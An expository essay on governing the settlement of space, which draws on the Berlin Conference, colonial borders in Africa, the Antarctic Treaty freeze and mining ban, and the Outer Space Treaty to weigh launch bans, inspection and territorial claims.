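The plan also requires a lot of surveillance, possibly of every large industrial facility. Some people would think this surveillance made the future worse, however narrow the rules. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen could watch less closely for minor offences such as tax evasion, and switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of one another's reach. Most lives might come after that point, but the nightwatchmen could then no longer prevent suffering within a galaxy.

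Forethought wouldn't trust any government with such power today. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules. It hopes future engineers will be able to prove that the software will do this.

Rival countries would also have to trust a system they had built together. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote code for nuclear inspections that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program made a detector accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it had kept. A proof might have caught that trick, but people can also disagree about what a proven program is supposed to do, and "astronomical suffering" would be much harder to define than a warhead.

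### Why launches would have to wait

A nightwatchman can control a settlement only if it arrives before anyone else has built up defences. If one group left without a nightwatchman, it could settle a star and launch more probes without one. Because defenders would have the advantage, these settlements would be hard to remove. Enforcement would therefore require that nobody launch until the nightwatchmen were ready.

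Forethought says this might take a while because people would need time to reflect on the rules, and because it might be better to wait until technology was close to its limits, when people would know which dangers to guard against. Later warnings would help only if they arrived in time. A warning about vacuum decay, for example, could never overtake the decay, since both would travel at the speed of light.

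The plan replaces a long reflection on everything humanity values with a shorter one on what to forbid. That should be easier to finish, but it would still require a ban on launches until then.

### Checking a ban on launches

A ban would be much easier to enforce while everyone was still in one solar system, where news of a violation would arrive within minutes or hours. Governments could inspect one another's launch sites, as they already inspect research stations in Antarctica. Inspectors would need to look for different things depending on the probe's speed and size.

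Inspectors today could hardly miss preparations to launch a fast probe. Getting one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes to 0.8c would take at least 9 × 10^20 joules, about a year and a half of humanity's present energy use. Even if the probe could survive an acceleration of a million times Earth's gravity, an electromagnetic gun would have to be about six million kilometres long, or 16 times the distance to the Moon. A laser wouldn't need a track, but at the same acceleration it would have to push the probe over the same distance.

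Slow probes are easier to hide but also easier to overtake. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years to reach the nearest star. A police craft travelling at half the speed of light could leave more than 33 years later and still get there first, provided its operators knew where the probe was going.

Small probes may be the hardest to control. Sandberg mentions a payload of less than a millionth of a gram, far lighter than the 30 grams in his plan with Armstrong. Inspectors could not search every spacecraft for something that small. Someone could also send a small self-replicating machine to a distant comet and have it build the launcher there. Collecting the energy for one fusion probe over 50 years would take nearly 600 billion watts, about the output of 600 large power stations, so sensitive telescopes might detect the waste heat. Governments would still need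 to track self-replicating machines as well as launchers.

A growing space economy would make cheating easier to hide. Millidge expects that a galactic civilisation could hide launches among its ordinary industrial activity, and the same could happen in the solar system much sooner. Suppose inspections began when the space economy was 1% of the size of Earth's, which is one of the triggers MacAskill suggests. If the space economy also used 1% as much energy as Earth's, launching one fusion probe would take all of its energy for about 150 years. After its energy use had doubled ten times, a launch would take all of its energy for about eight weeks, and after twenty doublings, for a little over an hour.

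## How occupation became title in Africa after the Berlin Conference

Governments have tried before to write rules for a race that had already begun. In November 1884, fourteen states sent delegates to Berlin to discuss trade and territory in Africa, where France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium were competing for the mouth of the Congo River. The agreement they signed the following February included a version of effective occupation, the rule that a territorial claim counts only if the claimant exercises real authority there. The delegates wanted to avoid disputes, but the rule also gave claimants a reason to establish themselves before their rivals did.

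### What the delegates agreed

Only two of the 38 articles in the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* set rules for new claims to territory. The Act also opened the Congo basin to traders of all nations, guaranteed free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and condemned the slave trade.

Under Article 34, a state that took possession of land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, had to notify the other signatories so that they could make any claims of their own. Article 35 required the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit.

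Neither article covered the interior. The Act didn't define how much authority was enough, set a deadline for establishing it, or name anyone to judge whether a state had done so. A state had to give notice when it made a claim, but not beforehand.

The terms were easier for protectorates, where a local ruler gave a foreign state control over external affairs and, at least on paper, kept control of internal ones. The foreign state had to announce a protectorate but didn't have to govern it, because Article 35 applied only to regions it "occupied". Germany, which had only just begun to acquire colonies, wanted a strict standard, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*. Britain, which already claimed many areas where it had little presence, resisted. The appendix to *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (2025), a study by the political scientists Jack Paine, Xiaoyan Qiu and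 Joan Ricart-Huguet, attributes the vagueness of the final rule to British resistance.

The delegates came from twelve European states, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* acknowledges that nobody consulted African representatives. Even Ethiopia and Liberia, which stayed independent throughout the partition, had no seat. The signatories nevertheless promised to look after the welfare of the people of the Congo basin.

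They had no way to enforce that promise. Around the time of the conference, governments recognised the claims of an association that Leopold controlled, which became the Congo Free State. Article 5 banned trade monopolies in the region, but Leopold's government declared supposedly vacant land to be state property, kept most of the rubber for itself and its partners, and forced people to collect it. Many historians think that millions died. The Act provided for an international commission to oversee the river and, in places without a colonial government, the trade rules, but governments never set it up. Belgium did not take the colony from Leopold until 1908.

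### How requiring presence rewards speed

A government that can claim a place by planting a flag can do so cheaply and wait to find out whether the place is worth anything. Waiting becomes risky when a claim needs people on the spot. The government must then pay for a treaty, a trading post or a garrison now, or accept that a rival may do so first. Its rivals face the same choice, and each new post makes the other governments more anxious. In 1893, the British foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, described his country as "pegging out claims for the future".

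Leopold raced to occupy Katanga, in the south of the Congo, even though his state's claim to it was already recognised. His map of 1885 included the region, although he had nobody there. When British imperialists such as Cecil Rhodes became interested in it, the British government told them that it had accepted the map and the matter was closed. Leopold still sent expeditions to establish his authority before Rhodes could. In December 1891, a member of one expedition shot and killed Msiri, the local ruler, who had refused to submit.

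In most places, occupation required much less than governing. Paine and colleagues find that governments came to accept treaties with African rulers as evidence of effective occupation, though few of the treaties led to any administration. British agents signed an average of 0.9 such treaties a year between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year between 1884 and 1893. A single treaty could secure a whole kingdom, because a treaty with a ruler whom others acknowledged as their overlord covered all the land under that ruler. France signed a treaty with the state of Futa Jalon, in what is now Guinea, in 1881 and used it to win Portugal's recognition of a French protectorate there. France didn't defeat Futa Jalon militarily until 1896.

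Arriving first didn't always secure a claim. In July 1898, the French captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda on the upper Nile with fewer than 200 men, after traveling for about two years. A much larger British and Egyptian force arrived ten weeks later. Britain and France came close to war before France withdrew. Britain could dislodge the first arrivals because it had more troops nearby, an advantage that attackers would probably lack across interstellar distances.

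The system did much of what the countries represented at Berlin had hoped. No two European powers went to war with each other over African territory before 1914. Almost all the violence fell on Africans, whom the rules had not been written to protect.

### Whether the conference started the scramble

By common estimates, Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths in 1914. Many historians reject the claim, common in popular accounts, that Europeans divided the continent at the Berlin Conference, and Paine and colleagues give figures to support them. They define the interior as land more than 300 kilometres from the coast, and compare the borders in place at each date with the 107 between colonies or countries around 1960.

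| Year | Interior claimed by Europeans | Borders with at least a first version | Borders in final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| 1895 | 58% | 55% | 25% |
| 1902 | 90% | 70% | 36% |

Two years after the conference, Europeans had claimed little of the interior, only 14% if the Congo Free State is excluded. The delegates set only the borders of the Congo Free State, and governments later revised most of those. Most of the division of Africa came through bilateral deals, especially from 1889 to 1894.

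The race had also begun before the delegates met. France took over Tunisia in 1881, Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, and Germany claimed several African territories in 1884. According to the appendix, Britain hurried to sign treaties along the Niger, and Germany claimed territory, to strengthen their positions at the conference. Negotiations over how to divide something can therefore speed up the race for it before anyone has agreed on a rule.

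Others give the conference a larger role. The German Federal Foreign Office thinks it accelerated the scramble by requiring states to establish authority throughout the territory they claimed, which drew them deep into the continent. Drawing in part on the historian Godfrey Uzoigwe, an article in African Arguments describes effective occupation as the conference's true innovation and argues that it made the scramble more military and more violent.

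The Foreign Office overstates what the rule required, since Article 35 applied only to coasts. If the article had driven the race, Europeans would probably have claimed the coast faster than the interior. Between 1887 and 1895, they took about 61% of the coastal land that was still unclaimed and about 46% of the unclaimed interior. This difference is only weak evidence that the article drove the race, because the coast was also easier to reach.

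Rivalry probably determined how fast governments claimed territory, and Article 35 mostly stated what they already believed about whose claims would prevail. Governments hurried to Katanga and Fashoda even though both were far inland, where the article had no legal force. A similar race could happen in space without a treaty that rewards presence, as long as governments expect whoever is there to keep what they hold.

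### How governments drew the borders

In 1890, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, joked that Europeans had been giving one another mountains, rivers and lakes without knowing where they were. That was true of many early borders, but governments later moved a lot of them. The median African border was first drawn in 1891 and last had a major revision in 1908.

Paine and colleagues examined treaties and diplomatic histories for all 107 African borders. Older political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly shaped 66 of them, or 62%. Rivers, lakes or the high ground between river basins were a main feature of 63% of the borders, and straight lines were a main feature of 37%. They found that only 18% mainly follow lines of latitude or longitude, compared with the 80% that economists have often repeated.

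The researchers also divided the continent into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. Allowing for other factors, a square on the edge of a precolonial state had a 24% chance of containing a modern border, compared with 14% for other squares. A square entirely inside such a state had a 7% chance, compared with 16% elsewhere.

Greed explains much of this pattern. A country that had a treaty with an African state could claim everything up to that state's frontier, so both the country and its rivals had good reason to find out where the frontier was. In 1890, Britain and France drew a straight line from the Niger to Lake Chad to mark the northern limit of Britain's claim through the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now Nigeria. As they learned more about how far Sokoto's authority extended, they moved the line in 1898 and again in 1904.

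Africans sometimes forced border changes themselves. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 and then gained a large amount of disputed territory by treaty. After the First World War, Britain took Gisaka, a district of Rwanda, for a railway route. Rwanda's ruler campaigned against the division with the help of Belgian officials and the Catholic Church, and Rwanda regained the district in 1924.

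### How courts treated possession

In the twentieth century, international judges had to decide what gave a state title to land, a legal right that others had to respect. The first important case concerned Palmas, an island about three kilometres long between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. The United States based its claim on Spain's, because Spanish explorers had supposedly discovered the island and Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898. The Netherlands based its claim on about two centuries of agreements with local rulers and other signs of authority.

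In 1928, the arbitrator, Max Huber, decided for the Netherlands. He held that discovery gave at most an incomplete title, which a state had to complete within a reasonable time by effective occupation. Another state's continuous and peaceful display of authority outweighed an incomplete title. Huber also held that the Dutch did not have to notify other countries, because the duty agreed in 1885 applied only to Africa.

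In July 1931, Norway announced that it had occupied part of eastern Greenland's coast, and Denmark objected that all of Greenland was already Danish. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Denmark in 1933. It held that a state had to intend to act as sovereign and actually exercise some authority, but that in thinly populated or unsettled regions very little authority might be enough if nobody else had a better claim. Denmark had passed laws, granted trading rights and signed treaties that mentioned Greenland, though it had not settled most of the disputed coast.

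Speed has limited value under these decisions. A state that arrived first and then did nothing could lose its claim, as Spain did in the Palmas case. Judges also usually disregard steps a state takes to improve its position after a dispute has begun, so a late rush to build outposts gains it little in court. But where land is empty and nobody has yet objected, a small early effort can secure a great deal.

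In 1975, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether Western Sahara had been *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, when Spain colonised it. Spain had proclaimed a protectorate on that coast in December 1884, while the delegates were meeting in Berlin. The court found that the territory had not been *terra nullius*, because its people were socially and politically organised and had chiefs who could represent them. It also found that Morocco and Mauritania had some historical ties to the territory, but none that should prevent its people from deciding their own future. Morocco nevertheless began to occupy the territory within weeks, and still controls most of it.

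### Why the borders stayed

The people who inherited the colonial borders had a chance to change them. In 1958, the All-African Peoples' Conference, a gathering of political and trade union leaders, rejected the borders and called for new ones. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* recounts that the new Organisation of African Unity (OAU) chose to keep the existing borders for stability in 1963, and that its successor, the African Union, did the same in 2002. At a 1964 meeting in Cairo, OAU member states pledged to respect the borders they had at independence, but Somalia and Morocco refused to accept the pledge.

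The principle is called *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess". It lets neighbours change a border by agreement, but a government that reopens one border invites claims on all its others. Colonial powers could revise borders more easily because a few of them ruled most of the continent and could trade one district for another. After independence there were dozens of governments, and any of them could refuse a change. The map therefore became fixed only about 70 years after the first hurried lines were drawn, when governments that mostly had no part in drawing them agreed that changing the borders would be more dangerous than keeping them.

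In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (2016), the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou estimated one harm of keeping the borders. They laid modern borders over a map of where 825 ethnic groups lived around the time of colonisation. They counted a group as split if at least a tenth of its homeland was in a different country from the rest, which was true of 229 groups, or 28%. They then compared split homelands with unsplit ones in the same country, using records of more than 64,000 violent political incidents from 1997 to 2013.

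Homelands split by colonial borders had about 57% more incidents, according to the American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016). An earlier version of the study (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou 2011, revised 2015) put the difference at about 40%, so the exact size is uncertain. Neighbouring countries' armies intervened more often in split homelands, and national governments were about nine percentage points more likely to discriminate against split groups. Surveys of more than 85,000 households in 20 countries found that members of split groups had less education and fewer possessions than other people in the same country.

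The comparison can show what the borders caused only if the split groups were otherwise similar to the unsplit ones. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked many features, including farmland, minerals, the slave trade and earlier wars, and found that split homelands differed mainly in being larger and more often containing a lake. Paine and colleagues are more doubtful, because they find that borders usually kept centralised states whole and more often divided peoples without such states, who might have had less influence over any national government. They warn researchers not to assume that African borders are random, though they don't dispute any particular study's results.

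Even if the borders did cause more violence, it isn't clear why. A common explanation is that divided peoples fight to reunite, which partly fits Somalia's wars with its neighbours. But the political scientists Christian Houle and Jeffrey Conroy-Krutz argue that divided groups should be less attached to their ethnicity than undivided ones. Discrimination and interference from neighbouring countries may explain more of the violence.

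Paine and colleagues also doubt that more careful borders would have helped much. Any fixed borders would have divided some peoples and forced others with no shared history into one country. If so, the main problem was that outsiders imposed the new states at all, and the same fourteen governments could have done similar harm after a century of study. A long reflection would give people more time, but time alone wouldn't have changed who took part in the Berlin Conference.

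### What carries over to space

As far as anyone knows, the asteroids and nearby stars have no inhabitants to conquer, enslave or expel, so the first settlement of space would not repeat the worst part of the colonization of Africa.

Empty places also lack some of the checks that slowed and corrected the race in Africa. A European agent usually needed an African ruler's signature, and a rival could challenge a claim by showing that the ruler didn't control the land. A probe's owner would need no signature from anyone at the destination and would find no older frontier to help set the limits of a claim. The nearest comparison on Earth may be the African deserts, where 78% of borders are mainly straight lines, compared with 24% elsewhere.

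If judges applied the reasoning of the Greenland case to an asteroid, a few robots and a set of regulations might be enough for a valid claim. The Outer Space Treaty currently prevents this by barring countries from claiming territory in space, although safety zones around lunar bases might let a country keep others away from a place it didn't own. If governments replaced that ban with a rule of effective occupation, everyone would have an incentive to send the cheapest machine that counted as being present.

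A duty to give notice would be worth copying, but the notice would have to come earlier. Under Article 34, a power gave notice when it made its claim, and rivals still had time to object, negotiate or send troops. Once a fast probe had left, notice would often come too late for other countries to act. Governments would need to announce launches well in advance, and other countries would need some power to delay them.

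Negotiations over space would resemble the Berlin Conference mainly in who was missing. Countries that can't launch anything could attend and object, but they would have little to offer in return for a share, and people who haven't been born couldn't attend. Africans shut out of the conference could still refuse to sign treaties, petition against a border or, like the Ethiopians, defeat an army. Future people won't be able to do any of these things until they are born, and by then settlers may have held the territory for centuries.

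## How the Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims

Governments stopped the race for land in Antarctica before anyone had won it. In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which froze territorial claims by leaving existing ones undecided and barring new ones. The treaty is worth studying for anyone who wants to delay the settlement of space, because the twelve countries never had to agree on who owned the continent.

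### Seven claims and two reservations

Antarctica has never had a native population, so claimants had nobody to conquer or sign treaties with. Between 1908 and the 1940s, Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom each claimed part of it. Most of the claims are wedges that meet at the South Pole, and Australia's covers about 42% of the continent. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land closest to South America. Nobody claimed the sector between 90° and 150° west, which is mostly Marie Byrd Land.

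The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims, but each maintained what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim", a right to claim territory later. American explorers had mapped much of Marie Byrd Land, but the US government had held since 1924 that discovery gave no title unless settlement followed.

After the Greenland judgment of 1933, small acts of government seemed enough to support a claim to empty land. Britain, Argentina and Chile, which all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, therefore opened post offices there, appointed officials and removed one another's markers. In 1952, Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but Argentina and Chile refused to accept the court's authority.

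The Chilean lawyer Julio Escudero had suggested in 1948 that countries suspend the argument over territorial claims for a while. Scientists gave governments a reason to try this. During the International Geophysical Year, a research programme in 1957 and 1958, twelve countries ran Antarctic stations regardless of whose sector they were in. The Soviet Union built several in the part Australia claimed and showed no sign of leaving. The same twelve countries negotiated the treaty, and Escudero was one of Chile's signatories.

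### How Article IV works

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) has five parts, and different countries needed different ones.

| Part | What it means | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Signing doesn't give up a claim already made | The seven claimants |
| 1(b) | Signing doesn't give up or weaken any basis for a claim | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union |
| 1(c) | Signing doesn't affect whether a country recognises another's claim | Everyone who rejected a claim |
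| 2, first sentence | Nothing done while the treaty is in force supports or undermines a claim, or creates sovereignty | Everyone who feared a race |
| 2, second sentence | Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one | Mainly the existing claimants |

The first three parts let countries with incompatible positions sign the same text. Australia can regard a Russian station in its sector as a foreign laboratory on Australian soil while Russia regards it as a laboratory on land that belongs to nobody, and the station can operate without either country giving up its view. The treaty also avoids some practical questions that would force a decision about who owns the land. For example, inspectors and exchanged scientists are subject only to the law of their own country, wherever in Antarctica they are.

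Under the first sentence of Article IV's second paragraph, opening or closing a base in Antarctica does not strengthen or weaken a country's claim. This removes the incentive to put people on the ground before a rival does, which drove the race in Africa.

This protection depends on the treaty surviving. If it collapsed, a court might still ignore everything countries had done since 1961, but the countries with runways, fuel and people on the ice would still be there.

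### Soldiers and inspectors

A freeze on claims would be dangerous if countries could use the time to fortify their positions. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article V bans nuclear explosions and radioactive waste. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls these bans vital because Article IV leaves all sovereignty claims unresolved. Soldiers may still support research in Antarctica, and often do, because few civilian organisations can supply a base there.

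Any country with a vote under the treaty can send inspectors to any station at any time. The inspectors may also examine ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points, and fly over any area. Countries must announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. In January 2026, American officials made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, according to Polar Journal.

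Inspectors can report a violation but can't punish it. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every country involved agrees. Inspectors can also find weapons more easily than they can judge what a laboratory is for. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a CSIS report that a satellite ground station at China's Qinling base could collect signals from Australia and New Zealand. The same equipment would also receive scientific data.

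### From a mining convention to a mining ban

The treaty doesn't mention minerals. *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, from the treaty's official handbook, explains that the negotiators raised the subject in 1959 but decided it was too early to deal with. In 1970, survey companies began to ask whether they could prospect in the surrounding seas. The governments with votes later urged everyone to hold off while they worked on rules, and in June 1988, after six years of negotiation, they concluded a convention that would have allowed some mining.

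The convention distinguished three stages. Prospecting covered surveys, small samples and shallow drilling, normally no deeper than 25 metres. Exploration meant drilling to measure a particular deposit, and development meant extracting it. Exploration and development needed an approved management scheme, and no stage could go ahead without enough information to judge the harm it might cause.

The 1988 convention on Antarctic mining couldn't take effect unless all seven countries with territorial claims joined. Australia's claim therefore gave it a veto over mining on the whole continent, even though most of the world doesn't recognise that claim. In May 1989, the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia wouldn't sign. His French counterpart, Michel Rocard, joined him in August, and the two proposed banning mining altogether. No country ever ratified the convention.

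Governments then negotiated *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol, in just under a year. They adopted it in October 1991, and it came into force in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to minerals except scientific research.

Three years earlier, the same group of governments had agreed to regulate mining instead of banning it. They could change course so quickly partly because nobody was mining in Antarctica, so no government stood to lose revenue. The episode shows only that countries will give up a resource they might want one day, not one they are already using.

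### What happens in 2048

The mining ban has no end date. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the belief that it expires in 2048 a common misconception and traces it to the rules for reviewing the protocol. From January 2048, 50 years after the protocol came into force, any country with a vote can call a conference to review it, which adds a second way of changing the ban.

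| | Unanimous amendment, possible at any time | Review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a change | All countries with votes, now 29 | A majority of the protocol's members, including 20 of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991 |
| To bring it into force | Ratification by all of them | Ratification by three-quarters of the countries with votes, including all 26 from 1991 |

The second route is only slightly easier. The three countries that gained votes after 1991 would lose their veto, but each of the 26 could still stop a change by refusing to ratify it. By either route, the ban stays until a binding system for regulating mining replaces it, and that system must protect every country's position on sovereignty.

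Any member can also leave the protocol if a conference adopts an amendment that has not come into force within three years. Withdrawal takes effect two years after the member gives notice, so an amendment adopted in 2048 could free a country to mine in 2053. But no country could bring this about alone, and seven of the original 26 could prevent it by voting against the amendment.

The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) reports that the treaty's voting governments declared their firm commitment that year to keeping the mining ban. In 2023, they issued another declaration against the myth that the ban expires in 2048. According to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, officials who celebrate these statements don't mention that the protocol could still fail under pressure.

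The freeze on claims is legally easier to escape than the mining ban. Since 1991, any country with a vote has been able to call a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty, though none has done so. An amendment at such a conference needs only a majority of the members present, including a majority of those with votes. If an approved amendment has not taken effect within two years, any member can give two years' notice and leave the treaty.

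### How well the freeze has held

In the treaty's 65 years, no country has left it, made a new claim in Antarctica or fought a war there. Its hardest test came in 1982, when Britain and Argentina, whose Antarctic claims overlap, went to war over the Falkland Islands. At the end of the war, Britain removed an Argentine base from Southern Thule, less than 100 kilometres outside the treaty area, but neither side extended the fighting into Antarctica.

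Some countries still act as though a presence in Antarctica could support a claim. In late 1977, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases so that her child would be born there. Under Article IV, the birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim. In 2004, Australia gave a United Nations commission data about the seabed off its Antarctic sector, but asked it not to consider the data for the time being. In 2020, Russia's state geology company announced that it had been assessing the oil and gas prospects of Antarctic waters, although Russia says its surveys there are scientific.

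It is hard to say when a survey breaks the mining ban. According to the treaty handbook, some geological research uses methods "virtually indistinguishable from those used in prospecting". It counts as research because the country announces it beforehand and publishes the results. Publication prevents one country from having private knowledge of where the oil is, but it also means everybody will know where to go if the ban ever ends.

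Countries also have a reason to build bases that is unrelated to claims, which is to gain a vote under the treaty. The twelve original signatories have permanent votes, but a country that joins later has one only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity", for instance by building a station or sending an expedition. Decisions require consensus, so any country with a vote can block them. According to *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026), from Japan's foreign ministry, 29 of the 58 members now have a vote.

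The research requirement is loose in practice. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that governments have never agreed on how much research is enough, and that countries with votes have no legal duty to keep doing a lot of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* reports that some scientists and others think stations and ships also give a country a geopolitical presence. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* recounts that in March 2025, China and Russia announced coordinated plans to build and modernise stations near each other in Marie Byrd Land, the sector no country has claimed. The stations can't create a claim while the treaty lasts, but they would put both countries in a good position to make one if it ended.

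### Consensus and the 2026 meetings

Politics also affects who gets a vote. When the treaty's members met in Hiroshima in May 2026, they could not agree to give votes to Canada, Belarus or Türkiye. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus since Russia's full-scale invasion, while China and Russia have blocked Canada.

The same meeting considered special protection for the emperor penguin, which is losing the sea ice it breeds on. Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that an overwhelming majority supported it. It didn't pass because China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The members did agree on two new smaller-scale protected areas. They will meet again in South Korea in May 2027.

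The sea has caused more trouble than the land, because people already make money from it. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, regulates fishing. In 2009, it promised a network of marine protected areas, but it has since created only two (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Its annual meeting ended on 30 October 2026 without adding another, for the tenth year in a row. Walters (2026) writes in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* that China and Russia have spent about 15 years blocking most proposals.

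This year, China appears to have proposed a protected area of its own, and members agreed to hold extra talks before the 2027 meeting (Eco News, 2026, *The Tide Is Turning*). Argentina and Chile, whose claims overlap on the Peninsula, are jointly proposing to protect the waters around it. The freeze probably makes that easier, since neither has to say whose waters they are.

Consensus protects whatever rule is already in force, so a single objection is enough to keep mining illegal or to keep an area open to fishing. Consensus also gets harder to reach as members join. If each government independently had a 95% chance of supporting a proposal, it would pass 54% of the time with 12 votes but only 23% of the time with 29.

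The krill fishery shows the risk of letting rules expire. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. A measure limiting how much of the catch boats could take from each area lapsed in 2024 because members couldn't agree to renew it. Catches in the region then rose to their highest level in decades. The limit on the total catch had no expiry date, and it still works. The fishery reached it on 12 August 2026 and had to close more than three months early, for the second year running (Walters, 2026, *The krill crisis*). Space laws would run the same risk if they ended after about 20 years unless governments renewed them, as MacAskill proposes.

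### Antarctica as a model for space

The comparison with space is nearly as old as the treaty. In 1959, the lawyers Philip Jessup and Howard Taubenfeld published *Controls for Outer Space and the Antarctic Analogy*. In September 1960, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that countries had just put Antarctica off limits to military preparations and could do the same in space. He proposed that no country claim a celestial body and that the United Nations verify every launch in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 included the ban on claims, but governments never accepted the checks on launches.

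People who want to settle space see the freeze as a failure because it prevented mines, towns and private land in Antarctica. They fear that a similar agreement would leave Mars with a few government laboratories. Supporters of a long reflection would be happy with that result for a while. Other critics object to who made the decisions. In 1982, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the United Nations that Antarctica belonged to the whole international community and that a small group of countries had no right to run it. Most countries still have no vote there, and giving votes only to countries with bases on the Moon would exclude even more.

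Whether a freeze on claims in space would hold depends on what the territory is worth, though supporters and critics both tend to assume it would hold. Suppose three countries claim the same coast, each has an equal chance of winning it, and contesting it would cost each of them $200 million. Each would gain on average from contesting it only if the coast were worth more than $600 million. A country with an 80% chance of winning would gain on average if the coast were worth more than $250 million. A freeze is therefore most stable when the prize is small and the rivals are evenly matched, as they roughly were in 1959. Inspection helps by making it harder for one country to get ahead in secret.

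| Condition | Antarctica in 1959 | The Moon | The rest of the solar system | Other stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low known value | Yes | For now | Only until extraction pays | Nothing to sell soon, but enormous in the long run |
| Few countries able to go | Twelve | A handful, plus companies | Fewer at first | None yet |
| Easy inspection | Yes | Partly | Harder as industry spreads | Only before launch |
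| Balanced claims | Roughly | No claims to balance | No claims to balance | No claims to balance |

The Moon is the closest match to Antarctica. Orbiting cameras can already pick out objects about a metre across, signals reach Earth in just over a second, and any base will need supplies from Earth for a long time. But few sites have both ice and nearly constant sunlight, and a base on one would occupy ground that rivals also want. Governments would be more likely to agree to a freeze on claims before they had built on those sites.

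The rest of the solar system holds far more resources than Antarctica, and there would be much less time to negotiate over them. In Antarctica, 21 years passed between the first enquiries about prospecting and the adoption of the mining ban, which was long enough for negotiators to spend six years on a convention that failed and still agree on a ban. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model of taking Mercury apart, a swarm of solar collectors doubles every eight months, so in 21 years it would grow about three billion times larger. Once one country was ahead, its rivals would have no leverage comparable to the overlapping claims on the Antarctic Peninsula.

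A rule like Article IV's, that nothing settlers do counts towards a claim, would do very little around other stars. Refusing to recognise a claim matters in Antarctica because a country there needs other countries. Without recognised title, it would struggle to attract investors, insure a mine or sell the oil, and its base depends on ships that others can inspect. Settlers around another star could keep and use everything they found without selling any of it to Earth or caring whether anyone there thought they owned it.

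## What present law allows on the Moon and asteroids

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in 1967, bans countries from claiming any part of space. Its negotiators could ban claims outright because no country had made one, whereas seven countries already had claims in Antarctica when governments froze claims there. The treaty doesn't settle who owns ice or metal once someone has dug it up, which matters more to a mining company than who owns the ground.

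### Two readings of the treaty

Article I of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (United Nations, 1967) makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". It lets every country freely explore and use celestial bodies and gives free access to all parts of them. Article II forbids countries to appropriate those bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or in any other way. Countries may therefore use celestial bodies but may not appropriate them through use, and neither article mentions mining.

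On the permissive reading, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars claims to the Moon or an asteroid itself but not to material removed from it, just as people can own the fish they catch on the high seas, which nobody owns. The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the lunar rock and soil they brought home as their own property, and in 1993 a buyer paid more than $400,000 at auction for a few specks of the Soviet material.

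On the restrictive reading, taking the useful part of a place is a way of appropriating it. Lunar ice doesn't replenish itself as fish stocks can, so a company that empties a deposit leaves nothing for anyone else. The distinction between a body and its material is even harder to maintain for small asteroids. One ten metres across might weigh about 1,000 tonnes, and a company that removed all of it would have taken the whole asteroid without claiming to own it.

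The argument that companies are exempt because Article II forbids only "national" appropriation is weak. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, and a company's title would be worth little unless a government enforced it.

### The Moon Agreement

Governments tried to fill the gap in 1979. The *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (UN General Assembly, 1979) declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning that they belong to all of humanity, which manages and shares them through an international body. The agreement also applies to the other planets and the asteroids.

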